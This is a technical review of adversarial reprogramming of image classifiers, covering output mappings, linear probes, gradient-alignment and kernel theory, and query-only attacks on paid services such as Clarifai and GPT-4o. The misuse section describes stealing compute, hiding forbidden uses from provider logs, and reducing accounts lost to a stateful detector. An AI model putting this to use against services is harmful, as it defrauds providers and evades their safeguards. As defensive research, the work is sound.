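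| Output mapping | ResNet-18, frame | ResNet-18, overlay | ResNeXt-101, frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary table | 27.2 | not reported | not reported |
| Table counted once | 37.2 | not reported | 47.6 |
| Recounted table | 40.6 | 43.2 | 50.0 |
| Probabilistic mapping | 45.3 | 49.3 | 53.2 |
| BLM+ | 46.7 | 50.7 | 53.8 |
| Trained linear layer | 56.3 | 60.8 | 71.9 |

With the same network and frame design, changing the mapping can more than double the average accuracy. The counted and probabilistic mappings are computed without gradients, so papers usually describe them as having no trainable parameters. However, the 102,000 weights for the flowers dataset still come from labelled target images.

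Cai and colleagues also tested computing the probabilities once, before training the program, and keeping them fixed. Average accuracy on ResNet-18 falls from 45.3 to 40.2%, and from 46.7 to 43.1% for BLM+. On house numbers, the fixed probabilities give 64.6%, compared with 73.5% for an arbitrary table. So fitting the mapping to the network's initial responses can be worse than not fitting it at all if the program later has to change those responses a lot.

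### When the mapping becomes a linear probe

A linear layer on the logits is very close to a linear probe on the network's internal features. ResNet-18 reduces an image to 512 such features and computes each of its 1,000 logits as a weighted sum of them plus a constant. Any weighted sum of the logits is therefore also a weighted sum of the features, up to a constant. The 1,000 logits are normally enough to recover the 512 features, so a layer on the logits can normally do everything that a probe on the features can.

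Chen and colleagues found that linear probes on ResNet-18, without any program, averaged 67.9% accuracy on the same 12 datasets, well above the 56.3% that Cai and colleagues got from a frame and a trained linear layer. The small images inside the frame may explain part of the gap. But with an overlay, where the image fills the whole input, the trained layer still reached only 39.9% on CIFAR-100, against 63.3% for the linear probe. Training only the layer, with no program, would roughly match the probe, so the joint training of program and layer must have found a poor combination or overfitted. Its accuracy therefore doesn't measure the limit of a linear mapping.

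*You Only Reprogram Once* supports this reading. In that paper, Li, Ansari and colleagues (2026) leave the program at its starting values and only fit the mapping. Their method is a form of linear discriminant analysis, a statistical technique from the 1930s. For each target class c, they compute the average vector of logits μ_c over the training images. They also compute a matrix Σ that records how much the logits vary within a class and which ones rise and fall together. An image with logits z then gets the score

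z·Σ⁻¹μ_c − ½ μ_c·Σ⁻¹μ_c + log π_c

for class c, where π_c is the share of training images in that class. The factor Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to differences between classes that are small compared with the variation within them. It also accounts for overlap between labels. If the scores for "cocker spaniel" and "English springer" always rise together, they are almost a single piece of evidence, but the probabilistic mapping computes a weight for each label separately and counts both.

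With 1,000 logits, Σ has a million entries, so the estimate of it can be unreliable. Li and colleagues therefore blend it with a simpler matrix in which all logits are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and choose the proportions that give the best accuracy on validation images. They need only one pass through the training images and no gradients.

Li and colleagues' mapping averages 68.6% on ResNet-18 with a frame and 78.2% on ResNeXt-101, the highest figures in these comparisons so far, apart from those of a version that also trains the program briefly. The mapping is in effect a good linear probe that needs only the network's outputs. Its ResNet-18 accuracy is within two points of Chen and colleagues' linear probe on 11 of the 12 datasets, and both reach 88.0% on the flowers.

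The accuracies of the earlier methods come from Cai and colleagues' paper, so differences in how the images were prepared may account for some of the improvement. On CIFAR-10, for example, the new mapping gets 86.2% and the trained linear layer 72.1%, although both are linear functions of the same logits. With an overlay, where image size should matter less, the new mapping's average lead over BLM+ is still 18.4 points.

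The mapping matters less when the user can choose the source labels. CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, scores how well an image matches a text, so the user can write the names of the target classes as the labels. With a trained program, Cai and colleagues got an average accuracy of 77.9% without a mapping and 79.3% with BLM+. With only 16 training images per class and no trained program, Li and colleagues' method still raised accuracy from 71.4% to 77.2%, averaged over four versions of CLIP.

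### How much the program contributes

Starting from their fitted mapping, Li and colleagues also trained the program for 20 passes and kept the original version whenever it did better on validation images. The next table compares the combinations on ResNet-18 with a frame. The first and fourth rows come from Cai and colleagues, the second and third from Li and colleagues, and the linear probe from Chen and colleagues. Accuracies are percentages, and the averages cover all 12 datasets.

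| Program | Output mapping | Flowers | House numbers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, 200 passes | Arbitrary table | 11.0 | 73.5 | 27.2 |
| Left at its starting values | Discriminant analysis on all logits | 88.0 | 72.3 | 68.6 |
| Trained, up to 20 passes | Discriminant analysis on all logits | 87.9 | 77.0 | 69.3 |
| Trained, 200 passes | Linear layer trained with the program | 76.7 | 82.1 | 56.3 |
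| None | Linear probe on the features | 88.0 | 65.0 | 67.9 |

How much of the accuracy is credited to the program depends on whether the program or the mapping is added first. With a trained program and an arbitrary table, replacing the table with the better mapping adds about 42 points on average. Training the program when the better mapping is already in place adds 0.7 points, or 1.2 on ResNeXt-101. On six of the 12 datasets, training adds nothing to the ResNet-18 average.

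High accuracy with a linear mapping is therefore mainly evidence about the features the network already computes. A network trained on photographs represents flowers in a way that lets a linear classifier distinguish most of the 102 kinds, and the input pattern contributes almost nothing to the accuracy.

The arbitrary table is a better test of what the pattern can do, because the table contributes no knowledge of the task. With this table, the programs did well on some tasks with ten classes, such as satellite images (82.4% accuracy), but failed almost completely on 196 car models (0.9%) and 397 kinds of scene (1.0%). Factors other than the number of classes also matter, since accuracy was 46.1% on 43 traffic signs but 9.3% on 37 pet breeds. The signs have simple, standardised designs and had 13 times as many training images as the pets.

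House numbers are the clearest case of a program making the network do something new. On ResNeXt-101, a linear probe gets 51.0% and Li and colleagues' mapping gets 56.5%, so the digits are hard to separate linearly using the network's ordinary responses. A trained program gets 79.0% with only a one-to-one table built in advance from counts. The table can't separate digits that the network confuses, so the improvement must come from how the program changes the network's responses to them.

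## Reprogramming through a query interface, misuse and defence

Most of the programs described so far were learned using exact gradients, which can't be computed without the source network's weights. But many networks run behind an online service that accepts an image and returns scores for a list of labels. Tsai, Chen and Ho (2020), in *Transfer Learning without Knowing*, showed that these scores are enough to learn a program without the weights, which makes the misuse that Elsayed and colleagues warned about in 2018 more realistic.

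### Learning a program from scores

To improve a program, a user needs to know how small changes to it affect the loss. Without the weights, they can only find out by trying changes. The user sends a few target examples with the current program and computes the loss from the returned scores. Then they change all the program's values slightly, in a random direction, and send the same examples again. If the loss falls, for example from 2.000 to 1.996, the user should move the program in that direction, and if it rises, in the opposite direction.

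Tsai and colleagues turn each trial into an estimate of the gradient:

d · [loss(W + βU) − loss(W)]/β · U

W is the list of the program's d adjustable values, U is a random direction of length 1, and β is the size of the trial step, here 0.01. In the example, the fraction comes to −0.4. The attack averages the estimates from q random directions and uses the average in ordinary gradient descent. Each example takes q + 1 queries per step, one for the current program and one for each direction. With 20 examples per step and q = 25, a step takes 520 queries.

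The estimate is very rough. One of their target images is 200 pixels wide and sits in a picture 299 pixels wide, leaving 148,203 values to adjust. With 25 random directions, the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is typically about √(25/148,203), or 0.013, so the two are almost at right angles. The search still makes progress because the errors differ from step to step and tend to cancel, while the small correct part adds up. Tsai and colleagues found that accuracy was low at q = 15, rose with more directions and then levelled off. *ZIP* (2025), a paper on learning prompts for vision-language models without gradients, reports that this kind of training works less well as the number of learned values grows.

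The method depends on scores because a tiny change to the input usually leaves the top label unchanged. A service that returned only hard labels would therefore give the same answer to both queries in most pairs.

### Three medical tasks

Tsai and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet networks with three medical tasks. For autism, they used grids of correlations between brain regions from 503 people with the condition and 531 without. For the five grades of diabetic eye disease, they used 3,000 training images and 2,400 test images. For seven kinds of skin lesion, they used 7,800 training images and 780 test images. They assigned five or ten ImageNet labels to each answer, chosen by counting the network's initial responses.

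The table gives test accuracies in per cent. The last two columns show reprogramming with exact gradients and with queries only.

| Task | Network | Trained from scratch | Fine-tuned | Program, gradients | Program, queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autism | ResNet-50 | 51.6 | 52.9 | 73.0 | 70.3 |
| Autism | Inception V3 | 50.2 | 52.1 | 72.3 | 70.1 |
| Eye disease | ResNet-50 | 73.4 | 76.6 | 80.5 | 79.3 |
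| Eye disease | Inception V3 | 72.1 | 74.2 | 76.4 | 74.3 |
| Eye disease | DenseNet-121 | 67.2 | 71.3 | 75.2 | 72.3 |
| Skin lesions | ResNet-50 | 72.1 | 76.9 | 82.1 | 81.7 |
| Skin lesions | Inception V3 | 70.9 | 68.6 | 82.0 | 80.2 |
| Skin lesions | DenseNet-121 | 70.2 | 68.9 | 80.8 | 78.3 |

Without gradients, accuracy drops by at most three points, which is surprisingly little for such a rough estimate. Reprogramming also beats fine-tuning in every row, by 0.1 to 18 points, but the largest margins reflect poor fine-tuning as much as good programs. On autism, the fine-tuned networks barely beat the 51.4% accuracy of always answering "no autism". There must have been enough data to learn from, because two earlier methods designed for this task scored 65.4% and 69.4%. In a further experiment with 15 photographs of each of 50 people, fine-tuning ResNet-50 to recognise faces gave 97.7% accuracy,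 and even training it from scratch gave 95.9%.

The team also used no data augmentation, the practice of adding altered copies of the training images, for any method. This treats the methods equally, but augmentation is a standard remedy for scarce data. Earlier researchers had used it to fine-tune a DenseNet to 78.7% on skin lesions, ten points above the figure in the table, and a ResNet-50 to 81.4% on eye disease, above the reprogrammed ResNet-50. The experiments therefore show that reprogramming works well with a few thousand images or fewer, but not whether it beats careful fine-tuning. They also don't include a reprogrammed random network, so they can't show how much of the accuracy comes from training on photographs.

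### The conjecture about fewer learned values

Zheng and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that reprogramming might do well with little data because a program usually has far fewer values to learn than a deep network has weights. Fine-tuning adjusts a very large number of those weights, which takes many examples. Their experiments didn't test the conjecture, since they always used 5,000 training images and made no comparison with fine-tuning.

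Chen, a co-author of the 2020 paper, makes a similar argument in his overview, but concedes that training only a network's last layer can involve a similar number of values. It can even involve far fewer. Inception V3 has 2,048 features before its last layer, so a linear classifier with two answers needs 4,098 values, against 148,203 for the autism program. According to the conjecture, training the last layer alone should have worked best because it involves the fewest values, but Tsai and colleagues mention in their supplement that fine-tuning every layer worked better.

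In *Prime Once, then Reprogram Locally*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) used even less data, adapting a vision transformer to classify ten kinds of satellite image with 16 training images of each. A program reached 70.6% accuracy, a linear probe 73.8%, and the two together 80.1%. This is only one dataset, but the results don't suggest that programs have a special advantage when examples are scarce.

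Programs need training data, especially when they are learned from queries. Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming*, halved the training set for skin lesions from 7,800 to 3,900 images. Depending on the network, accuracy fell by 3.5 to 5.6 points with exact gradients and by 3.4 to 8.9 points with gradients estimated from queries. A direct test of the conjecture would also halve the data for well-tuned fine-tuning, and would vary the number of values in the program while keeping the data fixed.

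### What the queries cost

Tsai and colleagues also reprogrammed three services that they could reach only through a paid interface. Two were Clarifai services that screen images for unsuitable content. The third was a traffic-sign classifier that they had trained with Microsoft's Custom Vision, which hides the trained model from the customer. The table shows their most accurate programs.

| Service | Source labels | Target task | Queries | Accuracy (%) | Cost |
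|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarifai, "not safe for work" | 2 | Autism | 24,000 | 65.7 | $23.20 |
| Clarifai, moderation | 5 | Autism | 23,800 | 67.3 | $23.04 |
| Clarifai, moderation | 5 | Eye disease | 26,400 | 72.8 | $31.68 |
| Microsoft, traffic signs | 43 | Autism | 10,230 | 67.8 | $20.46 |

The autism test set had only 104 people, so each of those accuracies is uncertain by about nine points either way, but they are still clearly better than guessing. The searches were also very short. The Microsoft figure equals 11 queries for each of 930 training examples, which is one pass through the data with ten random directions.

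Later studies made far more calls. Zhang and colleagues ran the 2020 method on ten image datasets, with the image-and-caption model CLIP as the service. The method used 613 million calls, including those for testing, and raised average accuracy from 57.2% to 61.4%. BlackVIP, a newer gradient-free method that computes a different pattern for each image, used 754 million calls and reached 62.9%.

Their own method, AReS, needs about 20,000 calls for all ten datasets and reaches 65.4%. It sends each training image to the service once, without any program, and trains a linear layer on a freely available local network to reproduce the service's scores. Then it learns a program for the local network with exact gradients and never uses the service again. AReS therefore copies some of the service's knowledge into the local network and reprograms that network rather than the service.

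Zhang and colleagues repeated the satellite-image task with Clarifai and GPT-4o, a general model from OpenAI that can be asked what an image shows. The costs below include classifying 8,100 test images.

| Method | GPT-4o accuracy (%) | GPT-4o cost | Clarifai accuracy (%) | Clarifai cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 59.4 | $14.60 | not applicable | not applicable |
| Method of Tsai and colleagues | 59.1 | $72.20 | 68.1 | $48.10 |
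| BlackVIP | 60.1 | $101.00 | 72.1 | $67.30 |
| AReS | 87.2 | $0.30 | 83.2 | $0.20 |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure on GPT-4o to the model's insensitivity to small changes in the image, which leaves the search with no change in output to measure. A small budget may also have contributed, since the prices imply only 32,000 to 48,000 training queries. But on LLaVA, an open model that received millions of calls, both gradient-free methods still performed slightly or clearly worse than the unadapted model.

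### Theft of computing and forbidden uses

Elsayed and colleagues named theft of computing resources as the most direct danger. Their example is an attacker who opens spam accounts by making the image classifier behind an online photo service solve captchas, the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated visitors. They saw another major danger in that someone could use a service for a task that breaks its provider's ethical rules, such as a kind of classification the provider had refused to build a classifier for.

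These were possibilities in 2018, and Zheng and colleagues still used the captcha attack as a hypothetical example in 2021 and 2022. None of these papers describes an actual theft. The work on Clarifai and Microsoft comes closest, but the researchers paid for every query.

The economics of reprogramming may explain thieves' lack of interest in it. The 2018 attack required the network's weights, and anyone who has those can run the network on their own computer. An attacker without them has to buy or steal tens of thousands of queries to find the program, then one more for every image. At the prices Zhang and colleagues paid, the query for each image works out to about $1.20 per thousand images on Clarifai and $1.80 on GPT-4o. At the Clarifai rate, the 613 million calls in their larger experiment would have cost over $700,000.

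A small open model has no such charges, though it needs a computer to run on. On the satellite images, a local vision transformer with a program and a linear layer reached 80.1% accuracy without help from any service, which is higher than everything in the last table except AReS. Zhang and colleagues trained their local models for all ten datasets in 3.7 hours on one graphics card. Stealing computation from a classifier therefore makes sense mainly when the queries are free or when the service has abilities that no open model offers.

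Someone who wants a classifier that a provider would refuse to supply can usually train one instead of reprogramming the provider's model. But reprogramming would help them hide their purpose, because the provider's records would show only ordinary labels such as "safe".

### Detecting similar queries

Adversarial training, the obvious defence, made almost no difference when tested in 2018. *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (2019) proposed randomising the network while it is in use, so that attackers can't rely on a fixed structure. Zheng and colleagues object that this defence was tested only against attackers who had the network's weights, a scenario they consider unrealistic.

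Zheng and colleagues' own defence relies on the fact that the gradient-free search has to send the same image repeatedly with tiny changes, which ordinary customers rarely do. A "stateful" detector stores each account's earlier queries. A small network turns every incoming image into a list of 256 numbers, so that similar images get similar lists. The detector then computes the average distance to the 50 most similar stored queries. If the average falls below a threshold, the provider blocks the account and the attacker has to open another. Zheng and colleagues set the threshold so that it would flag 0.1% of ordinary ImageNet photographs sent in random order.

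They tested the detector on AlexNet and ResNet-50 with the eye and skin tasks. They also considered an attacker who first learns a program on a different network under the attacker's control and needs the service only to refine it. The table gives one setting for each kind of attack, and the attacker loses an account with each detection.

| Task and network | Queries | Detections | Accuracy (%) | Queries, prepared program | Detections | Accuracy (%) |
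|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eye disease, AlexNet | 134,400 | 2,266 | 79.3 | 14,400 | 208 | 80.0 |
| Eye disease, ResNet-50 | 134,400 | 2,237 | 78.2 | 14,400 | 193 | 77.6 |
| Skin lesions, AlexNet | 51,480 | 980 | 79.7 | 4,680 | 78 | 78.7 |
| Skin lesions, ResNet-50 | 51,480 | 973 | 79.1 | 4,680 | 73 | 75.9 |

Since the detector needs 50 stored queries for comparison, it can catch an account on the 51st query at the earliest. In the first row, it caught one every 59 queries on average. Across all settings, it made 83 to 97% of the possible detections against a search from scratch and 68 to 89% against a prepared program. Preparing the program hardly protects an individual account from detection, but it cuts the number of accounts an attacker needs by a factor of ten or more. Needing two thousand accounts would probably stop most attackers, whereas needing 73 is only a nuisance.

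The true query counts may be higher than the paper reports. The reported counts match one pass through the test images, but the search it describes makes ten passes through a larger training set. For eye disease with 55 random directions, that search would take 1.68 million queries. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test an attacker who knows about the detector and tries to evade it, and that they assumed unlimited memory for old queries. False alarms could also be more common in practice than among random photographs, because honest customers send video frames and bursts of nearly identical pictures. The detector is aimed at the search for a program, and the study gives no separate result for a finished program, which the attacker sends with a new target image each time.

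*AI Product Security* (2023), a guide for developers, recommends more general precautions: protecting the model's parameters, updating it regularly and monitoring its use for unusual behaviour. Monitoring can't rely on people looking at the images, because adversarial programs can be made hard to see. Returning only hard labels would remove most of the information the search uses, but it would also withhold the scores from customers who need them.

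AReS incidentally avoids stateful detection because it sends each training image once and unaltered, leaving no near-copies to find. In the satellite task, a provider would see a customer classifying just 160 photographs. But such a customer also uses almost none of the provider's computing time. They take knowledge in the form of the scores, and protecting it requires limits on copying models rather than a detector for reprogramming.

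## Networks trained narrowly and networks trained broadly

Most of the image networks described so far had learned to distinguish 1,000 kinds of object. If a program exploits something this training leaves in the weights, a network trained on a much narrower task may contain less for it to exploit. The main evidence is a 2021 study by Zheng and colleagues, which grew out of a failed experiment. They tried to reprogram a small network that recognised handwritten Chinese digits to read Arabic ones. They expected this to be easy because both tasks involve handwritten digits, but it failed however they tuned the search.

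### Fourteen reprogramming tasks

The study covers 14 combinations of source network and target task. AlexNet, from 2012, and the more recent EfficientNet are well-known ImageNet architectures. CWNet, the network in the failed experiment, has only four convolutional layers and two fully connected layers of 200 units. The narrow source tasks were MNIST, with 60,000 training images, and ten Chinese digits from the HCL2000 database, with 7,000 training images.

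All the networks take pictures 224 pixels wide. Zheng and colleagues put the target image in the middle and learned a frame around it from 5,000 target images, then measured accuracy on 1,000 others. They always matched labels to classes in order, as in the 2018 experiments, but with ImageNet networks they compared the scores of only the first ten of the 1,000 labels. The frame therefore didn't have to keep the other 990 labels from scoring highest.

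The search started from a blank frame. Each of its 10,000 steps computed the average gradient over 50 images and moved every value in the frame by 0.005 in the direction that lowered the loss, regardless of the gradient's size.

The table gives the accuracies, in per cent, for the twelve tasks that had digits as the target. A dash marks a combination the study didn't include.

| Network | Trained on | Accuracy on MNIST | Accuracy on Chinese digits |
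|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 90.1 | 97.2 |
| AlexNet | MNIST | – | 49.1 |
| AlexNet | Chinese digits | 21.8 | – |
| AlexNet | nothing | 20.5 | 28.7 |
| EfficientNet | ImageNet | 90.6 | 98.1 |
| EfficientNet | nothing | 11.8 | 9.0 |
| CWNet | MNIST | – | 45.3 |
| CWNet | Chinese digits | 19.1 | – |

In the other two tasks, AlexNet and EfficientNet, both trained on ImageNet, classified CIFAR-10 photographs. AlexNet reached only 46.0% accuracy, and Zheng and colleagues conclude that reprogramming works poorly when the target task is complex.

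Searching for adversarial programs did not change the untrained EfficientNet's accuracy at all. This is weak evidence about random weights in general, because Englert and Lazić later reprogrammed untrained networks, including an EfficientNet, by correcting their normalisation layers. The original AlexNet contains no such layers, so its low untrained accuracy may have a different cause.

### One architecture with three kinds of training

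The AlexNet rows are the most informative, because the architecture stays the same and only the training changes. On MNIST, accuracy was 90.1% after training on ImageNet, 21.8% after training on Chinese digits and 20.5% without training. The last two figures differ by 13 images out of 1,000, which could easily be chance, so training the network on Chinese digits gave the program no measurable help in classifying Arabic ones. Training on MNIST did help with Chinese digits, raising accuracy from 28.7% to 49.1%, but training on ImageNet raised it to 97.2%.

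A network's size seems to matter much less than its training data. AlexNet and the much smaller CWNet differed by less than four points when both were trained on the same digits.

Zheng and colleagues propose that reprogramming works best when the target task is simple and the source network computes a complex function. They argue that a large network trained on a small, simple dataset may still compute a simple function because many of its layers end up doing almost the same thing. The similar results for AlexNet and CWNet fit this idea, but the study didn't measure how complex the networks' functions were.

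These source networks also differ in more than breadth. ImageNet has about 1.2 million training images, 20 times as many as MNIST and 170 times as many as the Chinese digits. It has 1,000 classes, while the digit datasets have ten each. The digit networks also trained briefly. They made ten passes through the data with ten images per step, or 60,000 weight updates on MNIST and 7,000 on the Chinese digits.

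The digit networks' training images also had large blank borders, a difference from photographs that Zheng and colleagues don't discuss. They padded small images with zeros to reach the required width of 224 pixels, so an MNIST digit fills 1.6% of the picture and a Chinese digit about 8%. The program occupies the border, which was blank in every training image, so nothing in training would have led the network to develop useful responses there. Photographs fill the whole picture, so an ImageNet network has learned to respond to patterns everywhere.

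The study also tried only one label table for each task, although there are 3,628,800 ways to match ten labels with ten digits. Zheng and colleagues argue that a better table would have made little difference. Before the search, the digit networks assigned all target images to very few labels, so a table based on those responses could improve at most three of the ten classes. This is a good argument against a table built once, before training, but a program changes the responses, and rebuilding the table during training might have helped more. Every network also used the same step size and number of steps, which may have suited the ImageNet networks better, although the team did try other settings for the original failure.

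To separate these factors, an experiment would keep the architecture, the number of updates and the kind of image the same. ImageNet has roughly 1,200 images per class, so one source network could be trained on 12,000 photographs from ten classes and another on 12 photographs from each of 1,000 classes. If the second network were easier to reprogram, the number of images couldn't be the reason. Two more networks could be trained on all 1.2 million photographs, one with the usual 1,000 labels and the other with the photographs sorted into ten broad groups. Comparing these two would show the effect of the number of classes separately from that of the variety of the pictures. Each network would need its own tuned search and fitted label table, and several repetitions with different starting weights.

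### The best program for a linearised loss

Zheng and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation of when reprogramming succeeds. For each target image i, let gᵢ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels in the frame, computed before adding any program. Let g be the average of gᵢ over n images.

Now suppose that the loss keeps changing at this initial rate however strong the program becomes. The average loss with program δ is then

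L(δ) ≈ L(0) + δ·g

Each value in δ has to lie between −1 and 1. The best choice for a pixel is −1 if its average gradient is positive and 1 if it is negative. A pixel with average gradient gⱼ then lowers the loss by |gⱼ|, and the best program lowers it by

|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |g_d| = ‖g‖₁

where d is the number of adjustable values. This sum of absolute values is called the ℓ1 norm. With two pixels and an average gradient of (0.3, −0.1), the best program is (−1, 1) and the loss falls by 0.4.

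According to the formula, reprogramming should work better when the frame has more pixels, because the sum then has more terms. It should also work better when the gradients for different images point in similar directions, because they then don't cancel when averaged.

The number of pixels did matter in the experiments, though not much. On MNIST, reducing the frame's width from 224 to 64 pixels removed over 90% of the adjustable values and lowered accuracy from 90.1% to 76.5% for AlexNet and from 90.6% to 70.6% for EfficientNet. Zheng and colleagues describe the frame's size as far less important than the agreement between gradients.

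### Measuring whether gradients agree

They measure agreement by a ratio they call gradient alignment:

r = ‖g‖₁ / (average of ‖gᵢ‖₁ over all images)

The ratio r is the share of the gradients' total size that remains after averaging. Suppose two images have the gradients (3, 1) and (1, −1). Their average is (2, 0), which has an ℓ1 norm of 2. The separate norms are 4 and 2, with an average of 3, so r = 2/3. Lowering the first pixel's value reduces the loss for both images, but the gradients for the second pixel have opposite signs and cancel.

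The ratio r reaches its maximum of 1 when no pixel has a positive gradient for one image and a negative gradient for another. The paper claims that r is 1 whenever the gradients are orthogonal (their inner product is zero), but this is incorrect. The gradients (1, 1) and (1, −1) are orthogonal, yet their average, (1, 0), has a norm of 1 while each of them has a norm of 2, so r = 0.5. In the paper's example, (0, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 0), r is 1 because no pixel is nonzero in both gradients.

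This error affects the interpretation. Zheng and colleagues suggest that high alignment is likely in images with many pixels, because independent random gradients are then nearly orthogonal. But for n such gradients, r is about 1/√n regardless of the number of pixels, which is 1.4% for 5,000 images. High alignment requires real agreement between images, which adding pixels doesn't create.

### Alignment before and after the search

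To predict success, alignment must be measurable before the search for a program begins. The next table shows alignment and accuracy, in per cent, for all seven AlexNet tasks.

| Trained on | Target task | Alignment before | Alignment after | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Chinese digits | 19.3 | 19.4 | 97.2 |
| ImageNet | MNIST | 29.0 | 18.8 | 90.1 |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 13.6 | 11.3 | 46.0 |
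| MNIST | Chinese digits | 14.5 | 9.1 | 49.1 |
| Chinese digits | MNIST | 92.1 | 5.3 | 21.8 |
| nothing | Chinese digits | 6.7 | 6.4 | 28.7 |
| nothing | MNIST | 5.0 | 6.0 | 20.5 |

Across all 14 tasks, alignment before the search did not correlate significantly with accuracy. This was mainly because the two networks trained on Chinese digits had by far the highest alignment, 92.1% for AlexNet and 92.8% for CWNet, but both failed on MNIST. In the other 12 tasks, alignment before the search was at least 13.5% for trained networks and below 7% for untrained ones. But that doesn't justify excluding the two failures, because alignment was supposed to predict them.

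The two values were probably high because the gradients shared a direction that didn't help the networks tell digits apart. Before the search, the networks gave nearly all the digits the same few labels. Suppose a network labels every picture "3". This is wrong for nine digits out of ten, and their loss falls if the score for "3" falls, so their gradients largely point the same way. A program that lowers this score makes every picture less likely to be called "3", but it doesn't help the network tell a 1 from a 7. Once the program has made that shared correction, each digit needs the score for a different label to rise, and the gradients conflict. Alignment for AlexNet accordingly dropped to 5.3% by the end of the search.

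Alignment after the search had a correlation of 0.98 with accuracy, which Zheng and colleagues take as confirmation of their model. Englert and Lazić object that the correlation is unsurprising and that it is unclear how anyone could use it for prediction, since one has to find the program first, and by then one can measure its accuracy directly.

One would expect a high correlation even if the successful networks had no special property. An image that the network classifies correctly and confidently has a gradient close to zero, so a good program leaves few gradients that could cancel one another. If only m images still have sizeable gradients, and these are random, r is about 1/√m. Among 1,000 images, r would rise from about 3% when 900 are still wrong to about 22% when only 20 are wrong. Part of the correlation may therefore arise only because higher accuracy itself raises r.

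The same alignment can also accompany different accuracies. With the 64-pixel frame, the ImageNet-trained AlexNet classified 76.5% of MNIST digits correctly at a final alignment of 7.2%. CWNet, trained on MNIST and reprogrammed with a full-size frame to classify Chinese digits, reached an alignment of 13.6% but classified only 45.3% correctly.

### What the linear formula leaves out

The formula predicts how far the loss will fall, but a lower loss doesn't always mean that the network distinguishes the images any better. Suppose that, whatever the digit, a network assigns a probability of 99.1% to the label "3" and 0.1% to each of the other nine labels. If the ten digits are equally common, the average loss is about 6.2. A program that makes all ten labels equally probable for every digit lowers the loss to 2.3, but accuracy remains at 10%.

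Programs in the small ReLU networks analysed earlier worked by switching off hidden units, which changed how the output responded to the digit. The linear formula leaves this effect out because it computes each image's gradient without a program and assumes that adding one doesn't change the gradient. A fuller approximation would need second-order terms, which multiply program values by digit values and describe how one affects the response to the other. A large ‖g‖₁ therefore can't show that the program has made the network process its input in a new way.

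The measurements also contradict the assumption that the loss is linear. If it were, every gradient, and therefore the alignment, would be the same before and after the search. In the worst case, the CWNet trained on Chinese digits, the alignment fell from 92.8% to 4.8%. Computing the average gradient once would also be enough to find the best program, but the actual search recomputed it 10,000 times. The formula therefore describes the first step of the search better than it describes the finished program.

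### A kernel explanation of the source network's role

Chung, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Model Reprogramming Demystified*, try to explain why a network that does well on its source task often reprograms well too. They use the neural tangent kernel, a measure of how strongly training on one example affects the output for another. For two inputs x and x′, and a network with one output, it is

k(x, x′) = ∇f(x)·∇f(x′)

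where each ∇f is the gradient of the output with respect to the values that training can adjust. In reprogramming, these are the values in the wrapper. For N training images, the kernel gives a table of N × N numbers. In an extremely wide network, ordinary training hardly changes this table, and the trained network's outputs follow from it by a formula known as kernel regression.

Two images are enough to see how the table affects learning. Let the kernel be 1 between each image and itself and s between the two images, and let the desired outputs be 1 and −1. The table has the eigenvalues 1 + s and 1 − s, and the smaller one determines how well the images can get opposite outputs. With a penalty σ on complicated solutions, kernel regression produces the desired outputs multiplied by

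(1 − s) / (1 − s + σ)

If σ is 0.1 and s is 0.5, the outputs are 83% of their desired size. If s is 0.99 instead, they are only 9% of that size, because a training step that raises one output raises the other almost as much.

Chung and colleagues generalise this to any number of images. If λ is the smallest eigenvalue and Y is the table of correct answers, the average squared error on the training images is at most

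σ/(σ + λ) · ‖Y‖²/N

A large λ therefore guarantees a small training error. They then try to show that λ for the reprogrammed network is large when the corresponding eigenvalue λ_S of the source network is large. When only the input transformation is learned, their bound has the form

λ ≥ C · λ_S/(λ_S + σ_S)

where σ_S is the source network's penalty. A large λ_S also guarantees a small training error on the source task, so it would be a common cause of success on both tasks.

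This argument needs strong assumptions. The source network must behave like kernel regression, and the output mapping must be linear. The input transformation must also make the source network's features respond strongly enough to target images, which according to the paper can't be checked in practice. For a trainable output mapping, an alternative condition can be checked, which is that the wrapped target images differ enough in how they resemble the source images. Ye and colleagues therefore group the account with theories that depend on properties of the source model rather than of the wrapper.

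Even if the assumptions hold, the bounds are trivial in the most common cases, which Chung and colleagues don't mention. The factor C contains the smallest eigenvalue of a kernel for the input transformation alone. An ordinary program adds the same pattern to every target image, so changing the pattern affects every wrapped image identically. The eigenvalue is therefore zero whenever there are two or more target images, and the bound reduces to λ ≥ 0. The bound for a trainable output mapping contains the smallest eigenvalue of a table comparing the labels of all pairs of source images. That eigenvalue is zero whenever there are more source images than classes, as in any normal dataset.

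The kernel account improves on Zheng and colleagues' formula by keeping a separate gradient for every image instead of only their average, so it can represent whether a program can move two images' outputs in opposite directions. But like the formula, it treats these gradients as fixed while the program changes, so it leaves out the switching of units.

### Deeper source networks

Chung and colleagues trained source networks on ImageNet-10, a subset of ImageNet with ten classes, and reprogrammed them for CIFAR-10 and house numbers. They kept the source dataset the same and varied the depth of the network, because they found that λ_S grew with depth. The experiments therefore test whether a better source network can be reprogrammed better, not whether broader training helps.

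One input transformation put a frame around a 24-pixel-wide image to make a 32-pixel-wide picture. With it, networks of several depths scored only 7 to 16% on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%. Their losses ranged from 4.7 to 26.6, all much worse than the 2.3 that results from giving all ten labels equal probability. Some losses fell as the networks became deeper, but with accuracies so close to chance, this mainly means that the deeper networks were less confident in wrong answers.

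The other transformation was a fully connected layer with about 5.3 million weights, which can make every output pixel depend on every input pixel. With it, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 38 to 48%, about the same as or slightly above that of linear classifiers on raw pixels. For plain convolutional networks with one to three layers, source accuracy rose from 62 to 71% and target accuracy from 38 to 45%. The ResNets did not improve in this way, with source accuracies of 66 to 68% and target accuracies of 47 to 48%.

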